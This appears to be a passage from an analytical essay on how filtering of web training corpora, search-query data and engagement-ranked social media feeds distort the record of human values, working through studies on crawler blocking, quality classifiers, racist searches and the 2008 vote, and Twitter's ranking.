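| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

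Suppose neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each publish a third of all news text, and the outlets that block crawlers are no bigger than the rest. A crawler that obeys robots.txt files would then collect news that is 19% neutral, 37% left-leaning and 44% right-leaning. Pew found that people with milder opinions were almost missing from political tweets, and blocking could similarly reduce the share of neutral news.

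The evidence that sites with politically balanced audiences block crawlers more than sites with skewed audiences is stronger than the evidence that left- and right-leaning sites differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the analysis on about 15,200 sites, which earlier researchers had placed on a political scale by matching Twitter accounts to US voter records and checking which party's voters shared each site. GPTBot was blocked by 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience, 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones. The difference between balanced and skewed sites is recent. In September 2022, they blocked Common Crawl at nearly the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0% respectively.

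The 58.0% figure supports only limited conclusions because it counts outlets without weighting them by how much they publish. It also describes OpenAI's own crawler, whereas most open corpora come from Common Crawl, and some large papers treat the two differently. The Washington Post and Le Monde, for instance, allow OpenAI's crawler under licensing deals but block other AI crawlers. A new refusal also doesn't remove text that was already collected. In FineWeb-Edu, an open English corpus, over 20% of the tokens from pre-2024 crawls came from pages that were off limits to Common Crawl by August 2025.

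Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that partisan text has grown as a share of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, but their figures are inconsistent. When they classify sites by audience, the strongly partisan share rises from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. When they use the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the combined left and right share rises from 38.2% to 47.2%. Partisan news outlets can't plausibly supply nearly half of a general web corpus, so these must be percentages of some smaller body of text, which the paper doesn't define. The partisan share may well have grown, but a tester shouldn't use these percentages.

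In a billion-token sample of unfiltered Common Crawl data, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a mix of languages and subjects similar to that of the most visited sites, but with more German and fewer adult pages.

### Copies and languages

Deduplication makes the largest cut in Essential-Web. Exact deduplication, in which software computes a number from each page's text and keeps one page per number, removed 63% of the pages. Many of these were probably repeat captures, made month after month, of pages that hadn't changed.

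Near-copies take more work. The software breaks each page into short sequences of words and measures the similarity $J$ of two pages, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. To avoid comparing every pair of pages in full, it compares compressed signatures. With the settings that Hojel and colleagues chose, the chance of catching a pair is:

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1 - J^{9})^{14}$$

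This comes to 99.9% when $J$ is 0.9, 44% when it is 0.7 and only 3% when it is 0.5. A copy reworded until half the sequences differ will therefore usually stay. Near-copies from different months also stay, because this step ran on each crawl separately.

Deduplication keeps roughly one copy of each text, however many times it was posted. This improves the sample when one office has published a text five hundred times, but it discards some evidence of people's values when ten thousand people have each posted the same prayer or petition because they believe in it.

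The language step is simpler and more drastic. It removed half of the remaining pages from Essential-Web, including any page with an English score below 0.6, unless the page looked like mathematics or code. A page that switches between English and Tagalog could easily fail. A tester using such a corpus should either define the target population as people who write in English or accept that the filtering excludes everyone else by design.

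### Word blocklists

C4, a 160-billion-token corpus from 2019, excludes any page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. A post about bowel cancer could be excluded for one anatomical term. A 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and others is the usual reference for the harm such rules do, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite it for the finding that these filters disproportionately exclude text from and about minorities. One likely reason is that people use listed words without any obscene or abusive purpose when they write about their own sexuality or about insults they have received.

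Developers still use the list, but less strictly. Essential-Web rejects a page only when it has more than ten matches, and exempts mathematics and code. A nurse's page that names a listed body part a few times would therefore pass this filter.

The newer rule is also flawed because it counts matches without regard to length. A friendly 30,000-word forum thread with one listed word in every 2,000 has 15 matches and fails. A 200-word rant with one listed word in every 20 has 10 matches and passes, as does a carefully polite argument for expelling an ethnic group. The rule mostly measures vocabulary and length, so it is a poor test of abuse.

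### How a quality classifier works

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 (2020) is the best-studied early example. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They trained a simple classifier, which uses only words and short word sequences, to distinguish 240 million words of reference text from 240 million words taken at random from Common Crawl. The reference text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier was right 91.7% of the time on text it had not seen.

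If $r(x)$ is how common a page like $x$ is in the reference text and $q(x)$ how common it is in the crawl, the ideal classifier of this kind gives the score:

$$P(\text{high quality} \mid x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + q(x)}$$

A page that is three times as common in the reference text as in the crawl scores 0.75. "Quality" here means resemblance to the developer's reference text, since the formula has no term for truth, kindness or good sense. Gururangan and colleagues found that the quality scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources, standardised test scores or literary awards.

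The main open corpora since 2024 use different reference material from the GPT-3 filter. FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama 3, a Meta model, rate half a million passages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a small model to imitate the ratings and kept text that scored at least 3. DCLM's developers again used a word-based classifier, but their reference text was instructions and answers, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4, plus text from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept the top 10% of pages. Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers into one score. Essential-Web labels every page by subject, page type, reasoning depth and other attributes, includes the DCLM score, and leaves developers to write their own filters.

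These newer filters let the output of earlier models influence which pages enter the corpus. A page written by a person can get into DCLM because it reads like an answer from GPT-4, whose style and tone came partly from post-training. How far this extends to the leading commercial models is unknown. Hojel and colleagues point out that even developers who release a model's weights rarely disclose what is in its training data.

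### Whose writing scores well

Web pages seldom identify their authors, so Gururangan and colleagues used text they could at least trace to a place. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, and matched each school to census and election data. Then they ran the rebuilt GPT-3 filter over the articles.

Papers from places with more expensive homes and more graduates scored higher, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.30. Papers from rural counties (−0.30) and from counties that voted more heavily for Trump in 2016 (−0.33) scored lower. These correlations are modest. Even the strongest, with the Trump vote, accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores, and part of that may reflect wealth and schooling. In a regression on 968 schools, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed, higher home values, more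 educated parents, larger school size, public rather than private status and an urban location were each associated with higher scores.

Subject and style also had large effects on the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher (out of 100) than one about food, other things being equal. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The lower score for "I" is a problem for anyone who wants a record of values, because people tend to use "I" when they explain what matters to them.

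The study shows that the filter scored some communities' newspapers higher than others'. Nobody labelled the articles' stances, so the study doesn't show that the opinions which survived were different. But people in rural and urban counties often disagree, and on those questions the filter would shift the balance of opinion, though a tester would have to measure how much.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Lucy and others used website creators' descriptions of themselves to measure which topics, regions and occupations quality filters amplify or suppress.

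### What is left

Wettig and colleagues also give the clearest picture of what a cleaned corpus contains. Their tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A large Llama model labelled 100,000 pages, and a small model trained on its labels then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. The researchers applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to this corpus, each time keeping about the top-scoring 15%. All figures below are percentages of tokens.

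| | Before a quality classifier | After FineWeb-Edu's | After DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | | |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| **Formats** | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
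| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Personal "about" pages | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

There is no topic for shopping, so product pages are the nearest match. They make up 11.5% of the text, while shopping sites make up 18.6% of the million most visited sites, though the first figure counts tokens and the second counts sites.

Politics, which here includes social issues and activism, makes up less than a tenth of the text before the classifiers run. Most of what a model could learn about people's values must therefore come from other pages, such as those about health, children or money. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cuts the social life topic, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, by nearly three quarters.

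The researchers kept about 15% of the text overall, so we can also use the table to roughly estimate how much of each topic and format survives. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps about 25% of the text on religion ($0.15 \times 8.1/4.8$) but only 4% of the text on social life. It keeps about 11% of the text in personal blogs, so it would probably discard what the nurse wrote. If she had instead written a neutral reference article on palliative care, she would have used a format where 63% of the text survives, but she would probably have left out why she kept him at home.

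The classifiers also remove most personal "about" pages, which show who the authors are, so it is better to study authorship before this step.

These categories are rough. On pages where the large Llama model was confident, the small one agreed with it 93.5% of the time on topic and 91.8% on format, but those figures don't show whether people would agree. For Essential-Web, Hojel and colleagues had six people label pages by subject, format, reasoning depth and educational level, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54. Each of the six agreed more with the two large models in the comparison than with the other people.

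Topic and format also don't account for much of what some classifiers do. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly drawn pages, matching the proportions of topics and formats that each classifier produces. This recovered 84% of the classifier's average gain on a set of benchmark tests for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM. Much of the gain from DCLM's classifier therefore comes from choosing among pages with the same topic and format. The classifier barely changes the share of religious text, but the religious pages it keeps could differ a great deal from those it drops.

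Developers choose filters mainly because the resulting models do better on benchmark tests, and the choice of test can reshape a corpus. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of topics and searched for the mixture that would do best on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The search cut social life from 4.8% of the corpus to 0.1% and multiplied the share of science and technology by more than six. When they searched for the best mixture for HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene, social life rose to 6.1%. A developer who tunes for exams will end up with almost no text about social life, even without deciding that it matters less than science.

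### Whether filters bring a corpus closer to what people endorse

A developer can reply that much of what filters remove is spam, boilerplate and abuse, which few people would defend. An unfiltered crawl gives a lot of weight to whoever publishes the most junk, so filtering could make the crawl a better record of human values.

For commercial text, the WebOrganizer figures support this. Product pages, spam and advertisements, and organisations' news and "about" pages together make up 18.8% of the text before quality filtering, 8.6% after FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 5.1% after DCLM's. Much of this text has no sincere author. The formats in which individuals mostly speak for themselves (personal blogs, comments and forums, reviews and personal "about" pages) make up 35.0% before filtering, 22.2% after FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 42.6% after DCLM's. The ratio of individuals' text to organisations'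 text therefore rises from about 1.9 to 2.6 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 8.4 with DCLM's. Some "personal" blogs are disguised marketing, so these ratios are probably too high.

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both remove advertising, but they treat ordinary people's writing differently. FineWeb-Edu's removes a good deal of it, while DCLM's keeps it, or at least keeps what reads a bit like GPT-4's writing. Whether filters help therefore depends on the classifier.

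A filter that removes abuse can also remove harmless pages by a minority group. Suppose 5 pages in 100 are abusive, and the filter catches 4 of them. One minority group wrote 10 of the other 95, and the filter wrongly removes 30% of those because of their vocabulary, against 5% of everyone else's. Abuse falls from 5% of the corpus to about 1%, which nearly everyone would welcome. But the group's share also falls, from 10% to about 8%, which people who endorse equal treatment would not want. A developer who reports only the drop in abuse leaves out the filter's effect on the group.

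Some abuse is sincere, so deleting it makes the corpus a less accurate record of stated values. Deleting it may still bring the corpus closer to what people would approve of after reflection, but that depends on the unproven assumption that people who write abuse would disavow it if they considered it calmly.

A researcher can test how a particular filter changes the balance of opinion on a particular question. Common Crawl's archive and several of the filters are public, so she can run a filter and take random samples of the pages it keeps and the pages it drops. Readers then label each page's stance without knowing which sample it came from. Suppose 55% of the pages on assisted dying are favourable before filtering, and the filter keeps 12% of the favourable pages and 18% of the unfavourable ones. The favourable share drops to 45%. If 45% of the public say they are in favour, the filter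 has corrected the corpus on this question, but if 60% do, it has made the corpus less representative. The result may differ for divorce or immigration, so she has to repeat the test for each question.

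## What search queries show about values, and what they do not

People search for things they would never publish, so search logs cover subjects that web authors don't write about. A tester could try to use these logs to find what a corpus leaves out. How well that works depends on which search data the tester can get and why people make the searches they do.

### Where search data come from

Most researchers use Google Trends, a free tool. Google explains that it takes a sample of searches, divides the number that match a term by all searches from the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100:

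$$T_{jt} = 100 \times \frac{n_{jt}/N_{jt}}{\max(n/N)}$$

Here $n_{jt}$ is the number of sampled searches for the term in place $j$ and period $t$, $N_{jt}$ is the number of all sampled searches there, and the maximum is the highest value in the request. If searches for "adoption" stay at 1 million a month while all searches grow from 1 billion to 2 billion, the term's index falls from 100 to 50. The peak also depends on the request. In Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, a training page for journalists, readers extend the time range to five years and watch the 100 move to a different date.

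Google Trends shows rare terms as 0. Google removes repeated searches by one person within a short time but leaves in some automated searches so that spammers don't learn it has detected them. It warns that Trends is not a scientific poll. Google (2025) announced a test version of an API that scales results consistently across requests, so researchers can combine them. The API covers five years and gives no absolute search numbers.

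A query log is more detailed than Google Trends because it holds each user's searches in order. *What Our Google Searches Reveal About Who We Really Are* (2017), a Hidden Brain radio interview, describes a study of Microsoft's Bing logs. Researchers took people who had searched for "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" and looked back at their earlier queries about symptoms. A search for indigestion followed by one for abdominal pain was a warning sign, while indigestion alone was not. Trends can't show this pattern because it doesn't link one person's queries. Companies rarely release logs, partly because in 2006 AOL published the queries of about 650,000 users without their names, and reporters identified one woman from what she had typed.

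Neither source records what the searcher approves of. To learn that, a researcher needs a panel of volunteers who let her record their searches and answer her questions. Panels are small, so they include few people who make rare searches. Members also know the researcher is recording their searches, and may use another device for embarrassing ones.

### Racist searches and Obama's vote

White voters who would refuse to support a black presidential candidate may not admit it to an interviewer. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, the economist Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) therefore looked for them in search data. He measured the share of each area's Google searches between 2004 and 2007 that contained a slur for black people. He used only the best-known slur, so that he couldn't try dozens of words and keep the ones that worked, and he left out the spelling common in rap lyrics.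 He stopped at 2007 so that dislike of Barack Obama, who ran in 2008, could not have caused the searches. About as many searches contained the slur as contained "Lakers", the basketball team, and about a quarter of the searches with the slur also contained the word "jokes".

Google withheld the figure for most media markets, the areas that share television stations, because too few people there had searched for the slur. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated the missing figures by requesting the figure for "weather", then the figure for searches containing either "weather" or the slur, and working out the difference. He downloaded each figure 5,000 times to average out the sampling error. This gave him estimates for 196 of the 210 markets. Together, those 196 held more than 99% of voters.

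He then compared Obama's share of the two-party vote in 2008 with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who had run in 2004:

$$\text{Obama}_j - \text{Kerry}_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_j + \text{controls}_j + \text{error}_j$$

$R_j$ is the search rate in market $j$, measured in standard deviations, and $\beta_0$ captures the national swing towards the Democrats. The controls included unemployment, the candidates' home states, region, age, education, ethnic make-up and subscriptions to gun magazines. They also included search rates for "African American", for the rap spelling and for a common swear word, since people in some areas may use more swear words in their searches.

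With every control in place, $\beta_1$ was −1.78, so Obama did 1.78 percentage points worse in a market where racist searches were one standard deviation higher. The average market was 2.34 standard deviations above the lowest, Laredo, Texas. Multiplying 1.78 by 2.34 gives an estimated national loss of 4.2 points in 2008, and the same method gives 4.0 points in 2012. With other sets of controls, the estimated loss ranges from 3.1 to 5.0 points in 2008 and from 3.2 to 6.0 in 2012. All these figures assume that prejudice lost Obama no votes in Laredo.

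The New Republic's *How Many Votes Did Racism Cost Obama?* argued that the estimate was much too high. Appalachia, where the search rate was high, had been leaving the Democrats for years. Ohio County in West Virginia had swung towards the Republicans, relative to the country, by an average of 4.9 points per election between 1992 and 2004, and by 5.02 points in 2008. The western states, where the rate was low, tend to favour whichever party is out of office. Two white candidates, Michael Dukakis in 1988 and Kerry in 2004, had also done relatively badly where the search rate was high. The New Republic conceded that the pattern was steeper for Obama.

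Some of Stephens-Davidowitz's checks test other explanations for the result. If it came from differences between the West and the South, controlling for the country's nine census divisions should have shrunk it, but the coefficient stayed at −1.49 in the version with only basic controls. Controlling for each area's swings between 1996 and 2004 moved the coefficient in the full version only from −1.78 to −1.73. The most convincing check uses polls from February 2008 that matched both Obama and Hillary Clinton against the Republican John McCain in all 50 states. Among white voters, Obama did worse than Clinton in states with more racist searches, and the search rate accounted for 49% of the variation in that gap. A general drift away from the Democrats would have hurt Clinton as well. She may have had special appeal in Appalachia, but polls in 17 states with another white Democrat, John Edwards,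 gave a similar result.

It seems likely, then, that Obama lost votes because of prejudice and that the searches were a good guide to where he lost them. How many he lost is less certain. The American Prospect suggested checking the result against research that used other measures, and pointed to a study by the political scientist Brian Schaffner. In Stephens-Davidowitz's own comparison, Schaffner's estimate is 2.0 points, and two other studies of individual voters give 2.3 and 2.7. He takes his higher estimate as a sign that people hide prejudice from surveys, but it could instead mean that the search method overestimates the loss. His 2012 result doesn't settle this, because it involves the same candidate and uses the same search data.

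### What a regional correlation can't tell

The study ranks places and does not identify prejudiced individuals. Stephens-Davidowitz reports about 7 million searches containing the slur in one year, and The New Republic converts his 4.2-point estimate into about 5 million votes. If each person who searched for the slur did so five times that year, there were 1.4 million such people. Most of the voters in the estimate would then never have searched for the word, and some who did may have voted for Obama.

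A search term can work well as a regional measure even when most people who type it mean something else. Across US states, the search rate for "God" accounts for 65% of the variation in belief in God, although the top search containing the word was for "God of War", a video game. If gamers are spread fairly evenly across the states, they raise the rate by a similar amount everywhere without changing how the states rank. But many of the individual queries aren't statements of faith, and the rate doesn't show what percentage of people believe.

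A tester could use regional search rates to check whether the corpus contains too little text from places where some attitude is common. To check whether it contains too much of the attitude itself, she would need to know how many people hold it, which search rates don't show.

### Whether searches are more truthful than surveys

In *Everybody lies*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2017) makes a much broader claim than in his paper. He calls searches a "digital truth serum" and the most important dataset ever collected on the human psyche. He argues that people admit most under the conditions in which they search: online, usually alone, and with no interviewer to impress. For comparison, he cites a survey of University of Maryland graduates whose answers researchers checked against official records. Fewer than 2% said they had graduated with a grade average below 2.5, when about 11% had, and 44% said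 they had donated to the university in the past year, when about 28% had.

These examples of social desirability bias show that surveys can be wrong, but they don't show that searches are right. The researchers could tell that the graduates' answers were false because the university had records, and search data also need to be checked against an outside record. Stephens-Davidowitz accepted this in the Hidden Brain interview, where he said that he trusts the data on racism because they match voting patterns, but that there isn't necessarily anything to check the data on sex against.

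One of his examples about sex shows what can go wrong. About 2.5% to 3% of American men tell surveys that they are mainly attracted to men, but about 5% of men's searches for pornography are for gay pornography. It is tempting to conclude that half of gay men lie to surveys. But the first figure counts men and the second counts searches. If 2.5% of men are gay and each makes twice as many such searches as other men, they account for

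$$\frac{0.025 \times 2}{0.025 \times 2 + 0.975} \approx 4.9\%$$

of the searches, even if every man told the survey the truth. The geography is better evidence of hiding. Surveys find far more gay men in tolerant states such as California than in Mississippi, while the search share is only slightly higher in California.

The same problem affects his figures on parents. In Stephens-Davidowitz (2017), in *Google confessional*, an excerpt from his book, adults with children are 3.6 times more likely than adults without to tell Google that they regret their decision. Let $p$ be the share of each group who feel regret and $s$ the average number of such searches per person who feels it. Then the ratio of searches per head is:

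$$\frac{Q_{\text{parents}}}{Q_{\text{others}}} = \frac{p_{\text{parents}}}{p_{\text{others}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{parents}}}{s_{\text{others}}} = 3.6$$

A mother who regrets having children may have nobody to tell except Google, while a childless woman who regrets not having them can tell her friends. If that makes regretful parents three times as likely to type their regret into Google as regretful adults without children, then searches 3.6 times as common among parents would mean that regret is only 1.2 times as common among them. Stephens-Davidowitz himself warns that Google can be biased towards "unseemly thoughts", and says the 7,000 or so American searches a year for "I regret having children" come from a small sample of those who have had the thought.

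He is less careful with autocomplete, the suggestions that appear as someone types. He reports that typing "Is it normal to want to" brought up "kill", and that the next suggestion was "my family". Google says that autocomplete reflects common queries, the user's location and the user's earlier searches, and that it removes some suggestions under its policies. It also says that people should not assume autocomplete lists the most popular searches.

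People also withhold things from search engines. According to a review of his book in Open magazine, Stephens-Davidowitz cites evidence that people made fewer sensitive searches after Edward Snowden revealed how widely governments were spying on internet users. So people may be more candid in searches than in surveys about subjects they can't discuss, but that claim doesn't extend to their values in general.

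### Why a query is not an endorsement

Suppose five people search for "assisted dying". One has motor neurone disease and wants it. Another has found a leaflet about it in her father's desk and is frightened. The third has an essay due, the fourth has just seen a news report, and the fifth is arguing with his brother about whether it is legal in Canada. A search log would contain the same two words five times. Only the first person has expressed anything like approval, and even he may think it should be illegal for other people.

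News events can change search queries within minutes. In a televised speech, Obama described Muslim Americans as friends, neighbours, "our sports heroes" and soldiers. Stephens-Davidowitz found that "athletes" then became the top noun following "Muslim" in searches, ahead of "terrorists" and "refugees", and stayed there for a day. He thinks the line about sports heroes made people curious. That is plausible, and much more likely than a large, sudden improvement in the country's opinion of Muslims. A tester who used that day's searches as a record of values would get a very different answer from one who used the previous day's.

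People also search for what they lack, fear or hide, and seldom for what they take for granted. If 9,900 of a town's 10,000 married people are content and have no reason to search for anything about their marriages, while the other 100 each search for divorce lawyers ten times, the town's log will contain 1,000 queries about ending a marriage and none about enjoying one. An archive of queries therefore greatly overrepresents doubt and trouble.

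Worry and interest can also lead to the same search. In the Hidden Brain interview, Stephens-Davidowitz says that American parents ask Google whether a child is gifted more often about sons, and whether a child is overweight more often about daughters. He concludes that parents are more excited by their sons' minds and more concerned about their daughters' looks. Bias among parents is a reasonable explanation, but a mother might search because she thinks weight matters, or because she is angry that other girls have been teasing her daughter about it.

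Some searches track a fact about society for reasons that have little to do with their content. When Stephens-Davidowitz looked for the query that best matched the US unemployment rate over one period, he found the name of a pornography site, rather than something like "new jobs" as he had expected. "Solitaire" also ranked high. He suggests that people out of work have more free time, which may be true, but anyone who compares thousands of queries with one series of numbers will find some that match by chance. His study of racism is more credible partly because he chose a single word in advance.

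### Pornography in every record

The figures on pornography are a good test of these distinctions, because they appear to contradict one another.

| Record | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Most visited sites worldwide, 2025 | Adult sites are 20.3% of the top thousand, 15.0% of the top ten thousand and 3.7% of the top million | Sites |
| Common Crawl, 2025 | Less adult material than among the top million sites | Text in a sample of pages |
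| US searches, in the 2014 paper | More contain "porn" than "weather" | Searches |
| Pornhub, 2015 | 2.5 billion hours | Viewing time |
| General Social Survey, in the 2014 paper | About 20% say they watched a pornographic film in the past year | US adults |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 64% say pornography is morally wrong | US adults |
| Pew, March 2025 | 52% say viewing it is morally wrong, 15% acceptable, 32% not a moral issue | US adults |

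The three percentages for adult sites come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti and differ because each covers more of the same ranked list. They correspond to about 203, 1,500 and 37,000 sites, so only 3.6% of sites between rank 10,001 and rank one million are adult. The percentages are shares of sites rather than visits, so the busiest site counts the same as the thousandth. The ranking is based on data from Google Chrome users who agreed to share it, and people who visit adult sites may be less willing to agree.

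Common Crawl has less adult material than the list would suggest, and filters later remove more of it. Part of the shortfall may arise because a crawl measures sites by their text, not their visitors. A video site can have millions of visitors and very few words, so even a perfect crawl would collect little from it.

Google doesn't publish the share of all searches that are for pornography, so the comparison with "weather" is a substitute. Stephens-Davidowitz contrasts it with the 20% of respondents who told the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, that they had watched a pornographic film. He offers the search figure as evidence that people are frank with Google, but the two figures are compatible. If 20% of people searched for "porn" six times a week and everyone searched for "weather" once a week, there would be 1.2 searches for "porn" for every search for "weather". The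 survey question may also miss people who watch short clips but don't consider them films. Some respondents surely lied, but these figures don't show how many.

The viewing time, which Hidden Brain took from Pornhub, is just as hard to convert into a number of viewers. The same total could come from 100 million people watching about half an hour a week or 10 million watching nearly five hours a week.

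Only the two moral surveys measure nearly the same thing, and their results are 12 points apart. Zeale (2026), a news site, reports that 64% of Gallup's respondents called pornography morally wrong, compared with 52% of Pew's. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* confirms that a majority did. Gallup (2026) offers two answers, "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong", and interviewers record "not a moral issue" only if the respondent volunteers it. In Pew's survey, which Evans and Corichi (2026) report in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, almost a third of people chose "not a moral issue". If three in eight of those people would say "wrong" when given only Gallup's two answers, Pew's figure would also be 64%.

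That can't be the full explanation, though. On gay and lesbian relations, 33% told Gallup they were "wrong", while about four in ten said so to Pew, which asked about "homosexuality". Gallup interviews people by telephone, whereas most of Pew's panel answers online. Some people may be embarrassed to defend pornography to an interviewer, and others to condemn gay people, which would push the two results in opposite directions. Opinion may also have changed in the 14 months between the surveys. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the share of Americans who find pornography acceptable in Gallup's poll has fallen by 9 points since 2022. Gallup asked only about 750 people each question, with a margin of error of 5 points.

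It would be easy to set the adult sites beside the moral surveys and conclude that people are hypocrites. Let $v$ be the share of adults who view pornography and $d$ the share who say that it is wrong. The smallest possible share who do both is:

$$\max(0,\; v + d - 1)$$

Pew found that 52% of adults call viewing pornography wrong. If 60% of adults view it, then at least 12% of adults do something they call wrong. If 48% or fewer view it, the viewers and the disapprovers could be entirely different people, and the two groups do differ somewhat. Evans and Corichi report that 58% of women call viewing pornography wrong, compared with 47% of men, and 67% of people aged 65 and over, compared with 45% of those under 30. A panel that recorded both browsing and opinions could measure the overlap directly.

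Pornography is underrepresented in Common Crawl relative to the most visited sites. The moral surveys can't be used to judge whether there is too much or too little of it, because a result such as "64% say it is wrong" doesn't imply any particular share of pages. A tester can instead compare the surveys with the balance of opinion on pages that discuss whether pornography is wrong. Adult sites contain few such pages, so removing every adult site could leave that balance almost unchanged. Removing every page that contains the word "porn", however, would also delete sermons against it.

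### From searches to published pages

Search queries mostly stay in search companies' logs. A few reach the web because somebody quotes them, as Stephens-Davidowitz does. Queries probably affect training data more through publishers, who find out what people search for and write pages to match. A publisher that sees many searches for "is divorce a sin" may commission an article with that title, which a crawler may then collect.

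There is reasonable evidence that people write web pages in response to search data. When Google announced its new interface, it said early user research had found that publishers wanted to track topics and spot trends, and that marketers and search-ranking specialists wanted to plan their content. But Google was describing demand for its own product. It gave no count of pages written because of search data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

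The effect is also unlikely to be proportional to the number of searches, because commercial publishers care about income. A page's expected income is the number of searches, times the share of searchers who open the page, times the income per visit. Suppose 5% of searchers open each page. If a question about grief gets 100,000 searches a month and each visit earns 0.2 cents, the page earns $10 a month. If a question about loans gets 5,000 searches and each visit earns 20 cents, the page earns $50. A publisher choosing by income would write about loans, although the question about grief gets twenty times as many searches.

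Search demand also affects which subjects pages cover more than which opinions they express. However many people search for whether divorce is a sin, a church and a law firm would still answer differently. But the wording of a query can favour one side. People who type "why divorce is wrong" will mostly open pages that agree, which gives publishers who want those visits a reason to agree too.

A news event can increase both searches for a subject and the number of pages about it, so a rise in pages after a rise in searches doesn't show that search demand caused the new pages. A researcher might be able to isolate the effect of search demand by using Google Trends, which shows 0 for terms with too few searches. She could compare subjects just above that threshold with subjects just below it, which have nearly the same number of searches. If publishers follow Trends, the subjects just above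 should gain more pages in later crawls. Google doesn't disclose the threshold, so she would have to infer it. Publishers can also get search volumes from Google's advertising tools, which would shrink the difference even if search demand had a large effect.

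## What people click on compared with what they say they want

People who say in a survey that they disapprove of pornography may not be the same people whose viewing is recorded in a log. To find out whether people act against their own wishes, a researcher has to record both what the same people do and what they say, preferably about the same items.

### Observing both in one person

In the simplest design, a researcher shows a person some stories, records which ones she opens, and then asks whether she wants more like each one, including those she skipped. The questions have to come second because asking them first could change what she opens.

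Suppose our gossip reader sees 20 stories, opens 8, and afterwards says she wants 8, including 4 that she opened. She didn't want half of the stories she opened, and she skipped half of the ones she wanted. But if her opening a story had nothing to do with wanting it, an average of 3.2 stories ($8 \times 8/20$) would still be on both lists. So her clicks are only weak evidence of what she wants.

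Asking about single stories can miss how people feel about a whole feed, since a person may be happy with one gossip story and hate a page of twenty. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a test in which participants fill in a survey about their values and then see two feeds of twenty tweets side by side. A program ranks one feed by their survey answers, and the other uses Twitter's engagement ranking.

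### What Twitter's ranking selected

Social media platforms mostly choose posts by predicting engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users wanted the tweets this ranking selected. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

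In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, behind an overlay that hid them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. This chronological timeline depends on whom a person chose to follow, but not on any prediction of what she will react to. Participants then answered these questions about all the tweets, in random order:

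- Is the tweet about a political or social issue? If so, how far left or right does it lean, is its author hostile to the other side, and how does it make you feel about your own side and the other side?
- How angry, sad, anxious and happy is the author, and how does the tweet make you feel?
- Do you want to see tweets like this when you use Twitter?

The table shows the average effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (SD) of the answers about chronological tweets.

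| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
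| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the effect on the author's anger was 0.75 SD and on the reader's anger 0.37 SD.

If the answers followed a bell curve with the same spread in both timelines, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations in anger would mean that a random tweet from Twitter's ranked timeline was angrier than a random chronological one 63% of the time, where 50% means no difference. Readers would want the ranked tweet more 52% of the time, or 45% when both were political. The ranking therefore changed how angry the tweets were much more than how much readers wanted them.

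The audit didn't record which tweets its participants clicked on. The evidence on engagement comes from Twitter's own randomised experiments, in which the ranked timeline increased the time users spent on the platform. So the audit shows that a ranking that increases use can select political tweets people want less, but it doesn't show how often people open a tweet and regret it.

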